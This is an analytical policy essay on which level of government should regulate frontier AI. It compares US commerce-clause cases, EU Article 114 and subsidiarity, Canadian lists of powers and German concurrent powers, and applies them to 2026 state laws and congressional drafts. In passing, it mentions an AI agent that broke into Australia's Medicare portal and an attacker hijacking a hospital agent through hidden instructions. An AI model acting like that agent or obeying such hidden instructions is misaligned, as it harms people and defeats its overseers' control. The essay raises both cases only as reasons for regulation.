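Harm that crosses borders leads states to require too little protection, which is a reason for Congress to set a minimum standard, or floor. In the example where a measure avoids $50 billion of losses, Congress could require the measure even though California would not. Congress would have no reason to stop California from going further, since most of the extra protection would go to people outside the state. A federal ceiling would remove that extra protection without making states require more.

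Incompatible duties are a better reason for a ceiling. If one state required developers to publish the full results of their biological weapons tests and another prohibited publishing them, no developer could obey both laws, and Congress would have to choose between them. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, gives a real example from online safety, where some laws require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information that could be used to do so. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois do not conflict in this way.

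A ceiling for incompatible duties can be narrow. In the publication example, Congress could decide what developers must keep secret and leave the states' audit rules alone. Alan Butler, the executive director of the privacy group EPIC, argues that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption resolve direct contradictions. His proposal would handle duties that a developer can't meet at the same time, but would do less about duties that are merely expensive to repeat.

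Exported costs can justify a ceiling on those expensive duties if the costs outweigh the duties' benefits. Revesz accepts uniform rules for products such as cars, where making a separate version for each state would lose the savings from mass production. He finds the argument less convincing for rules on how companies make a product, since goods made under different rules can still be sold in one market. A frontier law that forced developers to train a separate model for each state would be a strong candidate for a ceiling. The case is weaker for duplicate audits, because states could accept a single audit that met the strictest requirements.

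### When nobody knows the right rule

Another argument for local rules is that governments do not yet know which AI safety duties work. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy". In a successful example from Oates, states and cities tried several systems for trading pollution permits before Congress adopted a national one for sulphur emissions in 1990. Oates doubts that Congress would have adopted it without that experience.

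A mistake in a central rule applies everywhere the rule does. Suppose there are two ways to audit a developer, and experts think each is equally likely to find more of the serious flaws. If Congress imposes one, there is a 50 percent chance that every audit in the country will use the worse method. If Illinois tries one and New York the other, the states can compare results, and the one with the worse method can switch. The comparison would be unusually good because both states would be auditing the same companies.

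Comparing state policies works only for duties that can differ between states in practice. If California set a rule on training data and Texas did not, people in both states would probably use the same model, so nobody could compare the effects of the two policies.

Experiments with weak rules are also dangerous when a failure could harm the whole world. A state that tries a poor method of screening job applicants can correct it after some people have suffered, but if it lets developers skip basic security for their models, the harm may be impossible to correct, both there and elsewhere. This favours a central minimum standard for the most dangerous failures, with states free to try different methods above that minimum.

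A central law can also allow experiments. Ball proposes that government authorise several private bodies, each with its own methods, to certify frontier developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Competition between certifiers could reveal which methods work, but developers might choose the most lenient certifier. The government would therefore need to revoke the authorisation of certifiers whose checks were too weak, which would require some agreement on what a good check is.

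## Is an effect on the market a good test of who should regulate?

Harm that crosses borders is a good reason for a central rule, but American and European law mostly allocate power according to effects on trade. Under the market-impact test, the centre may regulate a matter if differing local rules would affect trade or competition across borders. Courts use the test to decide whether the centre had the power to pass a law. When Congress has not passed a law, American courts also use a version of the test to decide whether a state law burdens trade too much.

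### Wheat, guns and cannabis

Congress has only the powers that the US Constitution lists, including the power to regulate commerce "among the several States". Courts once read this power narrowly. In 1895 the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law did not apply to a combination with about 98 percent of the country's sugar refining capacity, because refining was manufacturing, not commerce. From 1937 the Court looked at an activity's economic effects instead.

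The best-known example is *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), which the U.S. Supreme Court summarised in *United States v. Lopez* (1995). Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, harvested about 12 acres more wheat than a federal quota allowed. He sold part of his crop and used the rest on the farm for animal feed, flour and seed. The Court upheld his penalty even for wheat that never left the farm. A farmer who grows his own wheat does not buy it, and although Filburn's effect on the price was trivial, the combined effect of many such farmers was not.

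*Lopez* was the first case in almost 60 years in which the Court found that a federal law exceeded the commerce power. A student had violated a 1990 federal law by carrying a handgun into his San Antonio high school. The government argued that guns in schools lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs and discourages travel. It added that frightened pupils learn less and become less productive workers. The Court rejected this reasoning 5–4 because it would have let Congress regulate almost anything, including marriage and local school curricula. Carrying a gun near a school was not an economic activity, and the law did not require prosecutors to show a link to interstate commerce in each case.

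Congress supplied that link in 1996 by limiting the offence to guns that have moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affect it. Federal appeals courts have upheld the revised law. Most guns have crossed a state line at some point, so the change made little difference to prosecutors.

In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court held 6–3 that Congress could ban locally grown cannabis that two patients used under California's medical cannabis law, because some of it might reach the illegal market and undermine the national ban. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation points out that if a federal power this broad were also exclusive, states could no longer regulate local business. Both Congress and the states can therefore regulate it until Congress decides otherwise.

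On these precedents, Congress can clearly regulate frontier developers, which sell access to their models across the country.

### Tobacco advertising

The EU's equivalent of the commerce power is Article 114, the treaty article the AI Act is based on. In 1998 the EU used an earlier version of this article to ban nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany challenged the ban, and the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled it in *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000).

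The Court held that differences between national laws were not enough to justify an EU law. An EU law must help to remove obstacles to trade that exist or are likely to arise, or appreciable distortions of competition. A common rule on magazine advertising could meet this test, because a country that banned tobacco advertisements might keep out foreign magazines that carried them. But the directive also banned advertisements in cinemas and on café ashtrays and parasols, which did nothing to help trade across borders. The directive also did not guarantee that magazines following its rules could circulate freely.

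The commentary *Scope of EC Harmonising Powers Revisited* reads the judgment as requiring a harmonising law to have a positive effect on trade between states. It reports that some members of the convention then drafting a European constitution wanted to write this condition into the treaty, but Article 114 still does not contain it.

The EU passed a narrower directive in 2003 that left billboards and sponsorship within one country to national law, according to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Advertising (Tobacco Products)*. Germany challenged this directive too, and the Court dismissed the whole case in December 2006, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The ban on press advertising covered even local newspapers that nobody exported. The Court accepted this because a law based on the article does not need a link to cross-border trade in every situation it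 covers. As in *Wickard*, a local activity could fall under a central rule because of the larger market around it.

Weatherill writes in *The Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising* that almost all later challengers have failed. He argues that the limits on the EU's power are imprecise in practice and that the case law has become a "drafting guide" that shows legislators how to describe a law so that the Court will uphold it. In the AI Act's recitals, the EU follows this guide by warning that diverging national rules may fragment the internal market, although no member state had a comprehensive AI law when the Act was passed.

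A drafting guide can still limit central legislators if it makes them change what a law does. The 2003 directive left out ashtrays and billboards, so the first judgment returned some power to the member states. Weatherill's criticism is stronger when legislators change only the reasons they give for a law. The AI Act seems closer to that case, because it harmonises the marketing of many systems that no member state had tried to regulate.

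### When Congress has said nothing

The Commerce Clause gives power to Congress and mentions no limit on the states, but American courts have inferred one, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Its main effect is to stop states from favouring their own businesses over those of other states. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* finds that none of the significant state AI laws it considers favours in-state businesses in this way, so challengers must argue instead that a law burdens interstate commerce too heavily.

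Courts assess that burden under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which held that an even-handed state law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, although the company already packed them more cheaply across the border in California. The Supreme Court struck down the order.

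The most important recent case was about a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers spent their pregnancies in very small stalls. About 63 percent of the state's voters approved the ban in 2018. Producers estimated that complying would raise farms' costs by 9.2 percent. In the question the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear in 2022, they pointed out that Californians eat 13 percent of the country's pork but raise hardly any pigs. They added that processors cut up each pig and sell the parts nationwide, so people in other states would pay for California's rule.

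The producers first argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected this, as NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) explains. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "many (maybe most)" state laws have such effects. For example, state taxes lead some companies to move, and environmental laws influence where they build factories.

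The producers also lost under *Pike*, but the justices disagreed about why. Six of the nine thought courts could weigh a law's economic costs against benefits such as animal welfare. Five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Only four held both views, one short of the majority needed to send the case back to a lower court to compare the burden with the benefits.

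### A state law that changes a model everywhere

Suppose New York banned the sale of any frontier model trained on detailed research into making viruses more dangerous. A California developer that wanted to keep its New York customers would probably remove that research from its training data, which would change the model for customers in every state.

The developer could not claim discrimination if New York companies had to follow the same rule. After *Ross*, the law's effect on other states would not be enough to defeat it either. The developer could stop selling in New York, just as a pork producer could leave California. New York's law would be harder to defend if it covered a model that a Texas company trained and used only in Texas. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished California's ban from an Illinois takeover law that directly regulated transactions with no connection to Illinois.

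The developer's best argument would rest on the *Pike* test, which can work against laws whose benefits fall mainly outside the state. Suppose the rule costs companies and their customers across the country $100 million a year and avoids $10 billion of losses worldwide, spread evenly over the world's population. Americans would avoid about $400 million of those losses, four times the cost, but New Yorkers, who are about 0.24 percent of the world's people, would avoid only $24 million. A court that counted every cost in the country but only the benefits to New Yorkers could strike down a law that made Americans better off overall.

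Judges rarely make such calculations. Three of the justices in *Ross* thought that nobody could weigh money against moral and health benefits in this way, and others might avoid comparing money with the risk of mass deaths. So it is hard to predict how judges would treat this law.

Critics of state AI laws argue that AI differs from pork. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* contends that AI development affects interstate commerce and free speech much more than older products did. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, claims that many state bills impose out-of-state costs that far outweigh their local benefits. But the pork producers also argued that they could not easily make a separate product for California. A larger national market increases the burden, which matters under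 *Pike*, but it does not restore the rule that all nine justices rejected.

The argument for treating AI differently is also weaker when developers can apply a rule in one state alone. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, a *Texas Law Review* essay, argues that the validity of a state internet law should depend partly on whether companies can tell which state a user is in. Developers can vary a model's answers by state but not its training, so a state rule on training burdens other states more than a rule on answers does.

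Colorado's 2024 AI law might have supplied a test case. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, xAI argued that the law reached any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever it was developed. xAI also argued that the law failed the *Pike* test and that compliance might require retraining its Grok model. Colorado replaced the law before the court ruled on either claim.

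The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be much easier to defend. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities laws, because developers have to disclose how they manage risk but the state does not decide which models are good or bad. CSIS found that the state frontier bills that became law match what the industry already does, which suggests they add little burden. The Illinois audit requirement goes further and will cost more, but companies can commission an audit without changing their models.

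Frazier (2026) wants a stricter limit on states in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute. He argues that more than a century of Supreme Court decisions contain a principle against state laws that obstruct national access to important goods and technologies. By his own account, the principle had no name until he gave it one, and *Ross* would be a serious obstacle to getting a court to apply it.

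### "An inherently interstate phenomenon"

The Trump administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 20 under Executive Order 14365, recommends that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, which the dormant Commerce Clause does not do. The framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that matters for foreign policy and national security. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that earlier White House AI documents set out strategy, while this one explicitly asks Congress to legislate.

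The factual claim is largely right. Developers raise money, rent computers and sell their models in many states, and a dangerous model could harm people in all of them. Congress may therefore regulate AI development, but this alone does not prevent states from regulating it too. Pork production is also interstate, yet California may still decide which pork its shops sell. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that the Constitution leaves it to Congress to decide when state law must yield to a national rule, and that states have often been the first to regulate new technologies.

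A supporter of the White House could answer that this is why it is asking Congress to act. But harm that crosses borders is a reason for Congress to require more protection than the states would. The framework would stop states from regulating AI development, yet it doesn't recommend that developers test models for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents or publish safety plans. On catastrophic risks, it recommends only that national security agencies learn what frontier models can do and plan for problems, partly by consulting developers. It also opposes creating any new federal body to write AI rules.

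Congress could still decide that such duties would do more harm than good, or that 50 sets of them would slow American companies in competition with China. These are arguments about which duties are worthwhile, and the fact that AI crosses state lines does not settle them, because it is as much a reason for a strict federal law as for a weak one.

The reference to foreign policy and national security strengthens the case for federal regulation in some areas. If New York required developers to share their security plans with a foreign government, it would interfere with federal diplomacy. Requiring them to publish a general safety framework hardly interferes, especially since California's law lets developers remove information to protect national security.

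The White House also does not apply its market argument consistently. Its framework would let states keep zoning powers over AI infrastructure, rules for their own use of AI (including in schools and policing), and general laws against fraud and harm to children. Some of these matters have large effects on interstate trade, but the White House leaves them to the states because of their subject.

### Three rules under the test

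The market-impact test does little to limit what central authorities can regulate, as applying it to three very different rules shows. One makes developers publish a safety framework, another restricts AI in school exams, and the third makes a company get a local permit for a data centre.

| Rule | Effect on trade across borders | Can the centre regulate it? | Can a local rule stand if the centre is silent? |
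|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Developers sell the same model in many states | Yes | Very probably |
| Restrict AI in school exams | Schools buy software from national suppliers | Yes, at least by regulating the suppliers | Yes |
| Require a permit for a data centre | A refusal limits computing capacity for customers elsewhere | Yes | Yes, if it does not favour local companies |

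An effect on the market is easiest to show for the duty to publish a safety framework. The duty applies to companies that sell across the country, and different national formats could also hinder developers in the EU.

School exams look like the sort of subject that *Lopez* left to the states. A federal law that punished pupils for using a chatbot in an exam might fail for the same reason as the gun law. But Congress could forbid companies to sell exam software without certain safeguards, because selling software is an economic activity and the country's roughly 13,000 school districts make up a large market. The EU has done something similar. The treaty bars it from harmonising national education laws as such, but the AI Act, as an internal market law, classifies systems that grade pupils or detect cheating in tests as high-risk.

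One county's refusal of a data centre permit may matter little to the national market, but if hundreds of counties refused, developers would have less computing power and customers might pay more. Under *Wickard*, Congress could consider the combined effect of these refusals. The EU has also used Article 114 to regulate permits, in its Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024, which limits how long national authorities may take to decide on factories that make technologies such as solar panels and batteries.

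The centre therefore has the power to make all three rules, and local versions would probably survive until it acted. Because the test lets both levels regulate nearly everything that matters for AI, it does not help decide which of them should.

### Possible repairs

One way to fix the test would be to let the central authority act only if local differences distort trade by more than a set amount. Courts already require a "substantial" effect in the United States and an "appreciable" distortion in some European cases, so a statute could replace those words with a number.

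Suppose a central authority could act only where the effect on the market exceeded $100 million a year. Publishing separate safety frameworks for several states might cost a developer $1 million a year, while a county that refused a permit could send a $10 billion data centre elsewhere. The central authority could override the county's decision but could not require a safety framework, although dangerous models affect people elsewhere far more than most data centres do. Raising the threshold could therefore remove the authority's safety powers before its power over local planning. The result would change if safety duties delayed profitable models, but it would still depend on companies' costs rather than the danger to the public.

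Subsidiarity is a more promising fix. Under Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, where the EU shares a power with its member states, it may act only if they cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the EU can achieve it better. A German state can set rules for AI in its own exams without help from Brussels, but Germany cannot easily stop developers elsewhere from cutting back on safety tests to beat a careful German rival to market. A court that enforced subsidiarity would therefore leave rules on exams to the states and let the EU regulate safety testing.

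In practice the Court of Justice has been very reluctant to enforce subsidiarity, and it is not known to have annulled any EU law for breaching it. Whether a law meets the requirement depends heavily on how legislators describe their aim. Member states can often achieve safe exams themselves, but only the EU can create one set of rules for exam software across the EU. The drafting guide that Weatherill describes can help legislators describe their aim too.

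National parliaments can also object to a draft EU law within eight weeks. Each country has two votes, and in most fields the Commission must review the draft if objections reach a third of the votes, or 18 of 54. Parliaments have reached the threshold only three times, in 2012, 2013 and 2016, and never over the AI Act. The Commission withdrew the 2012 proposal, on the right to strike, but denied that the proposal breached subsidiarity. It kept the 2013 and 2016 proposals.

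Under the proportionality principle in Article 5(4), an EU law may not go further than its aim requires. The Court usually strikes down a broad policy choice on this ground only if it is manifestly inappropriate, but it has been stricter when a law restricts fundamental rights. A 2006 EU directive required telecommunications companies to store records of their customers' calls and messages. Ireland argued that this was a crime-fighting measure and not a market rule, but lost in 2009 because differing national storage duties affected companies' costs. In 2014 the Court annulled the directive because it interfered too much with privacy. Proportionality protected customers in that case, but it would give less protection to a member state that wanted to write a stricter AI law of its own.

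The United States has no general counterpart to subsidiarity. Courts ask only whether Congress had a rational basis for finding a substantial effect on commerce. They do sometimes protect states in how they interpret federal statutes. In a 1971 case that *Lopez* discusses, the Supreme Court refused to assume that Congress had significantly changed the balance between federal and state power without saying so clearly. But in 2016 the Court declined to presume in a state's favour when a federal statute had an express preemption clause. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act is such a clause, so whether the Illinois audit law survived would depend mainly on how a court read the clause's wording.

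## Is a list of subjects a better test?

Under the subject-matter test, the central government may regulate any matter under a listed subject, whatever its effect on trade. The US Constitution also lists the powers of Congress, but the commerce power has grown so broad that the rest of the list rarely limits Congress. Canada and Germany rely on longer lists, and their courts still strike down central laws that go beyond them.

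### Canada's two lists

Canada's constitution has one list of subjects for the federal Parliament and another for the provinces. Section 91 in the Government of Canada's *The Constitution Acts, 1867 to 1982* gives Parliament about 30 subjects, including currency, banking, defence, patents and criminal law. Section 92 lets the provinces make laws on hospitals, municipal institutions, most local works and "Property and Civil Rights in the Province", and section 93 adds education. Most of these powers are exclusive, so Ontario could not pass a banking law even if Parliament had not passed one.

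The two lists together are supposed to cover everything. *The Distribution of Legislative Powers* (Brideau, Brosseau and Lowenger, 2022), a guide for Canadian legislators, explains that even a subject that did not exist in 1867 must fit under an existing power. It adds that nobody can tell who controls a subject just by reading the lists. Courts have read "property and civil rights" so broadly that it covers labour law, contracts, consumer protection and the regulation of professions, but they have read Parliament's general power over trade and commerce much more narrowly.

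That narrow reading is the main difference from American law. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously advised that Parliament could not use its trade power to create a single national securities regulator. Most of the proposed law governed the everyday business of brokers and investors, which is a provincial matter even though shares trade nationwide. Parliament could still act against risks to the financial system as a whole. An American court applying the market-impact test would easily have upheld the entire law.

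### What a law is mainly about

Canadian judges decide which list a law belongs to by identifying its dominant purpose and then looking for a matching subject. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Impact Assessment Act* (2023) describes the method. Judges identify the purpose from the law's text, preamble, parliamentary debates, and legal and practical effects. They must describe it precisely, because a vague description such as "health" could fit both lists. They must also settle on the description before they consult the lists, so that they do not choose a description to suit the result.

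Side effects do not count against a law. Ontario could require hospitals to keep a doctor in charge of any AI system that recommends treatment, even though developers in California might have to redesign their products, because the law would still be about running hospitals.

Under the double aspect doctrine, the same activity can also have both a federal and a provincial aspect. Parliament makes drunk driving a crime, while the provinces suspend drunk drivers' licences to keep the roads safe. Both laws apply, and the federal one prevails if they conflict. The Court warns that even on a shared topic, each law must still be mainly about something on its own government's list.

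### The national-concern doctrine

Section 91 also lets Parliament make laws for the "Peace, Order, and good Government of Canada" on matters that the constitution does not assign to the provinces. Under the national-concern doctrine, this power can cover a subject that neither list names. Courts seldom apply the doctrine because doing so permanently gives Parliament exclusive power over the new subject.

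The Supreme Court of Canada's *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021) sets out what the federal government must prove, with evidence:

- **Importance.** The matter concerns the country as a whole. This is only a threshold, and Parliament does not gain power over a field just because it is important.
- **A distinct and indivisible matter.** It must be specific and different in kind from provincial matters, not a local problem that has become common. The provinces must also be unable to deal with it.
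- **Acceptable impact on the provinces.** The harm to others if Parliament could not act must outweigh the loss of provincial autonomy.

Provincial inability has three conditions, all of which must hold. The provinces must lack the constitutional power to pass such a law, even by acting together. Leaving one province out must jeopardise the scheme in the others. And a province's failure to act must have grave consequences outside its borders. A serious risk of future harm satisfies this third condition, but extra costs or inefficiency from overlapping rules do not.

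The doctrine therefore resembles the economic argument about externalities, though it sets a higher bar. It would support a central rule against a catastrophe that one province could inflict on the others, but not a rule meant only to save companies the cost of filling in ten different forms.

### Carbon prices and impact assessments

Two rulings show how much the drafting of a federal law matters. Both began as references, in which a government asks a court whether a law is constitutional.

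In the 2021 case, three provinces challenged a 2018 federal law that priced greenhouse gas emissions. The law was a backstop that applied the federal price only in provinces whose own pricing systems were too weak. Six of the nine judges upheld it. They described its subject as minimum national standards for carbon pricing, which is much narrower than climate change or even emissions. The provinces could have agreed on a common price, but any of them could have withdrawn later, so they could not guarantee a minimum. Polluting businesses might then have moved to the province with the lowest price. The impact on provincial power was limited because each province could still design its own system.

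Justice Suzanne Côté agreed that Parliament could set such a minimum but objected that this law left the federal cabinet to set it. One clause let the cabinet's regulations override the statute. Justices Russell Brown and Malcolm Rowe would have rejected the law entirely.

In 2023, however, five of seven judges found the federal review scheme in the Impact Assessment Act of 2019 unconstitutional. It required developers of "designated projects", such as large mines, to go through a federal review of the projects' effects on the environment, health, society and the economy. The judges upheld only a separate part of the Act, on projects that federal authorities carry out or finance on federal land or abroad.

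The majority gave two reasons. First, officials had to weigh a long list of factors, many unrelated to federal subjects, so they could end up deciding whether a provincial mine was a good idea overall. Second, the Act defined "effects within federal jurisdiction" so widely that the phrase covered effects outside that jurisdiction. The two dissenting judges would have presumed that officials would use their powers lawfully. According to Blakes, a Canadian law firm, the ruling was formally advisory, but the federal government accepted it. Parliament amended the Act in 2024.

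Neither list includes the environment or AI. A federal AI law would resemble the carbon law if it required every frontier model to pass a minimum test of whether it helps with biological weapons. That law would address one danger and impose one duty, and the provinces could regulate everything else. A federal law would instead resemble the impact-assessment scheme if it let a minister decide whether any large AI project was in the public interest, after considering jobs, privacy and health.

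The federal government would have more trouble proving that AI poses a serious risk than it had with carbon emissions. The Supreme Court of Canada noted in 2021 that everyone in the case, including the provinces that opposed the law, accepted that climate change was a grave threat. Experts disagree much more about how likely an AI catastrophe is. A court might accept test results as proof of a serious risk if they showed a model helping with weapons, but a general forecast would be weaker evidence.

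### Germany's concurrent powers

The *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949) gives the federation exclusive power over subjects such as defence, citizenship and nuclear energy. Its list of concurrent powers includes economic law, labour law and medicines. Under Article 72, the 16 states may legislate on these subjects as long as, and to the extent that, the federation has not.

The words "to the extent" can prevent a state from keeping a stricter law. In 2020 Berlin capped rents for most of its flats. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the cap void in 2021 because federal law already regulated rents for privately financed housing and, in the court's view, did so conclusively. The federal rules protected tenants less, but Berlin could not add to them. If Germany put frontier AI on this list without further conditions, a weak federal law could block stricter state laws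 in the same way.

For some concurrent subjects, including economic law, the federation must also show that a federal rule is necessary to create equivalent living conditions or to preserve legal or economic unity. German judges have enforced this condition much more strictly than EU judges have enforced subsidiarity. In 2005, when the condition also applied to federal rules on universities, the Constitutional Court used it to strike down a national ban on tuition fees.

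Since 2006 German states have also been able to deviate from federal law in a few listed fields, such as nature conservation, water management and university admissions. The more recent law prevails, whichever level passed it. New federal laws in these fields normally take effect only after six months, which gives states time to respond. Germany added property tax to the list in 2019, and Bavaria now taxes land and buildings by area, while the federal model uses their value.

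A list therefore does not settle how much local law survives. That also depends on what kind of power the centre receives.

| Type of power | Example | Local law before the centre acts | Local law afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Banking in Canada | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Concurrent, centre prevails in a conflict | Agriculture in Canada | Allowed | Valid unless it conflicts |
| Concurrent, centre can close the subject | Rents in Germany | Allowed | Valid only where federal law leaves room |
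| Concurrent, with deviation | Nature conservation in Germany | Allowed | The more recent law prevails |
| Concurrent, local law prevails | Old age pensions in Canada | Allowed | Valid even if it conflicts |

An exclusive power is the riskiest for AI safety, because it prevents local action even if the central government does nothing. Letting states deviate from central rules would suit the use of AI in schools but not tests for dangerous capabilities, because a state could deviate by setting weaker requirements.

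### Development and deployment

The simplest list of subjects for AI gives "development" to the central government and "deployment" to local governments. Development means training a model and preparing it for release, while deployment means putting it to use. The White House framework of March 2026 roughly follows this division in asking Congress to stop states from regulating development.

The line works for easy cases. The choice of training data affects every user, while a school's choice of tutor mostly affects its pupils. But some activities fall on both sides of the line. The Canadian method handles these better because it classifies a rule by its purpose rather than by the stage of the activity.

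A hospital that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further) on its own patient records is technically developing AI. A central government with exclusive power over development could therefore displace a local rule requiring patients' consent, even though that rule is about medical privacy. A rule against using fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards against helping with weapons has a different purpose and belongs with the central government. The amount of compute used does not distinguish the two cases. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, but someone can remove safeguards with far less.

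A developer's internal use of its own model is hard to classify because it can be both use and development, as when a company has an unreleased model write code for its successor. Calling this deployment would leave its regulation to the state where the company has its offices, even though an internal agent can do harm elsewhere, as the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal did. A rule requiring developers to monitor and contain such agents would therefore be a central matter. But if the company used the same model to choose which employees to dismiss, a rule giving those employees a right to appeal would be ordinary labour law.

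An agent that can order medicines, book operations and read outside messages in a hospital has a double aspect. A local rule could require a nurse to approve every dose. A central rule could require the developer to test whether an attacker can take over the agent through instructions hidden in a message, since the same attack might work in thousands of hospitals. Canada already divides responsibility for medicine in a similar way. Brideau and colleagues note that Parliament regulates the production and sale of drugs, while the provinces run the hospitals that give them to patients.

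The two rules could still conflict. A central law might require the developer to be able to shut the agent down remotely at any moment, while a provincial law might forbid anyone outside the hospital to interrupt a system during surgery. Under Canadian law, the central rule would prevail, but only to the extent of the conflict, so the province could still require the hospital to have staff ready to take over.

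The security of model weights shows most clearly why a model's stage is a poor guide to which government should have control. A developer may keep the weights on its own servers before release and let a large customer hold a copy afterwards. A line drawn at release would move the same file from central to local control that day, although a stolen copy would be equally dangerous before and after. Weight security also fits the Canadian idea of provincial inability well, because one province with lax rules would endanger all the others. Local governments could still apply fire codes and planning rules to the building that houses the servers. The central power should cover only dangerous models. Otherwise it would cover every small model on a university's computers.

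### Objections to lists

Critics of lists can point out that labels lead to litigation. Parliament passed the carbon law in 2018, and the provinces' challenges lasted until March 2021. Appeal courts in Saskatchewan and Ontario upheld it, while Alberta's did not. Much of the argument was about how to describe the law's subject. The legal test can also change during a case. *Supreme Court of Canada Re-writes the National Concern Test* (Bankes, Leach and Olszynski, 2021) makes that point in its title. An AI developer could use similar uncertainty to delay a safety duty for years.

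The market-impact test causes less litigation over central power mainly because challengers usually lose. Any limit that courts enforce will lead to some lawsuits. Canada's reference procedure reduces that burden, because a government can ask a court about a law without waiting for a company to break it and be sued. American federal courts do not give advisory opinions, so disputes over an American list of subjects would probably take longer to resolve.

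Lists also become outdated. Canada's constitutional list includes telegraphs, lighthouses and Sable Island, but not aircraft or the internet. A list of AI subjects written in 2020 might have left out agents. Legislators can amend a list, as Canada did for unemployment insurance in 1940 and for natural resources in 1982, but constitutional amendments are slow. A list in an ordinary statute is easier to change, though that also makes it easier for the legislature to take power from the states by adding subjects.

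The list of subjects in Canada's constitution has a flexible entry that partly solves this problem. Parliament can declare that a local work, such as a railway, is for the general advantage of Canada and then regulate it. Brideau and colleagues count more than 472 such declarations, most of them for local railway lines. Parliament has also used this power for nuclear energy, which is not on the list. It could probably use it for a data centre too, but a model is not a physical work, so the power might not cover one that developers trained abroad.

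The most serious objection is that a broad heading can make the rest of the list irrelevant. Canada's criminal law power requires only a prohibition, a penalty and a valid purpose, such as security or health. Parliament has used it to regulate tobacco advertising, guns and toxic substances. It could probably also use it to ban the release of a model that fails a weapons test, without proving a national concern. But if Parliament could criminalise every careless use of AI in a school or hospital, the list of provincial subjects would barely limit its power.

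Judges can prevent this by looking past the form of a law. In 2010 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down many federal rules on fertility clinics because they were about medical practice, even though Parliament had backed them with criminal penalties. The ban on human cloning, which Quebec had not challenged, remained. But the judges were closely divided, so how far a broad heading in a list reaches depends heavily on who sits on the court.

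### Compared with the market-impact test

A list of subjects separates cases that the market-impact test treats alike, such as safety frameworks, school exams and data centre permits. In Canada, exams belong to the provinces under section 93, and data centre permits are also provincial unless Parliament declares the site to be for the general advantage of Canada. Parliament would have a good argument for a minimum safety framework for frontier models, but only if it could prove a grave risk to people in other provinces. These results match how far harm spreads much more closely than market size does.

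The list is also more useful to a local legislator who wants to know in advance whether the centre could override a bill. Under the market-impact test, the centre could override nearly any bill.

But the market-impact test adapts to new technology without an amendment, and it deals better with the cost of duplicate rules. If all ten Canadian provinces required their own audit of the same model, the extra expense would not give Parliament power under the national-concern doctrine to replace the ten audits with one. Under a list of subjects, the central government can prevent such duplication only if the list expressly includes that power.

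## How could central powers over frontier AI be listed in a statute or treaty?

A list of subjects limits a central government only if courts can tell what the list covers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have tried two wordings for frontier AI since June 2026, and Trahan has outlined a third. The three differ mainly in how much state law they displace.

### Three American drafts

Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The draft's definition of development, quoted in Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), covers what a developer does with a model before deployment, such as choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. According to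 eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, states would have kept generally applicable laws and common-law remedies, which are judge-made rights to sue.

In exchange, developers of frontier models would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to outside reviews. The main duties would have applied to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). These duties would have expired after three years (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

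The sponsors then divided the draft. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 11 bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Section 9 of that bill is narrower than the draft, which displaced every law on development. It bans states, with no expiry date, from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting.

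Trahan's revision of November 19 would turn the federal standard from a ceiling on state laws into a floor. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. Developers would also have to disclose any recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to develop further models largely without people) and have it audited. Trahan promised in a press release that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. She may advance the revision without Obernolte.

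The table applies the three versions to six state measures. The last column is partly guesswork because it assumes Trahan will leave the rest of the July bill unchanged.

| State measure | June draft | FRONTIER Act (July) | Trahan's revision (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Displaced for three years | Probably displaced | Stands if at least as strict |
| Annual outside audit | Displaced for three years | Probably displaced | Stands if at least as strict |
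| Security rules for model weights | Probably displaced before deployment only | Probably stands | Probably stands |
| Notice to people whom a company assesses with AI | Probably stands | Stands | Probably stands |
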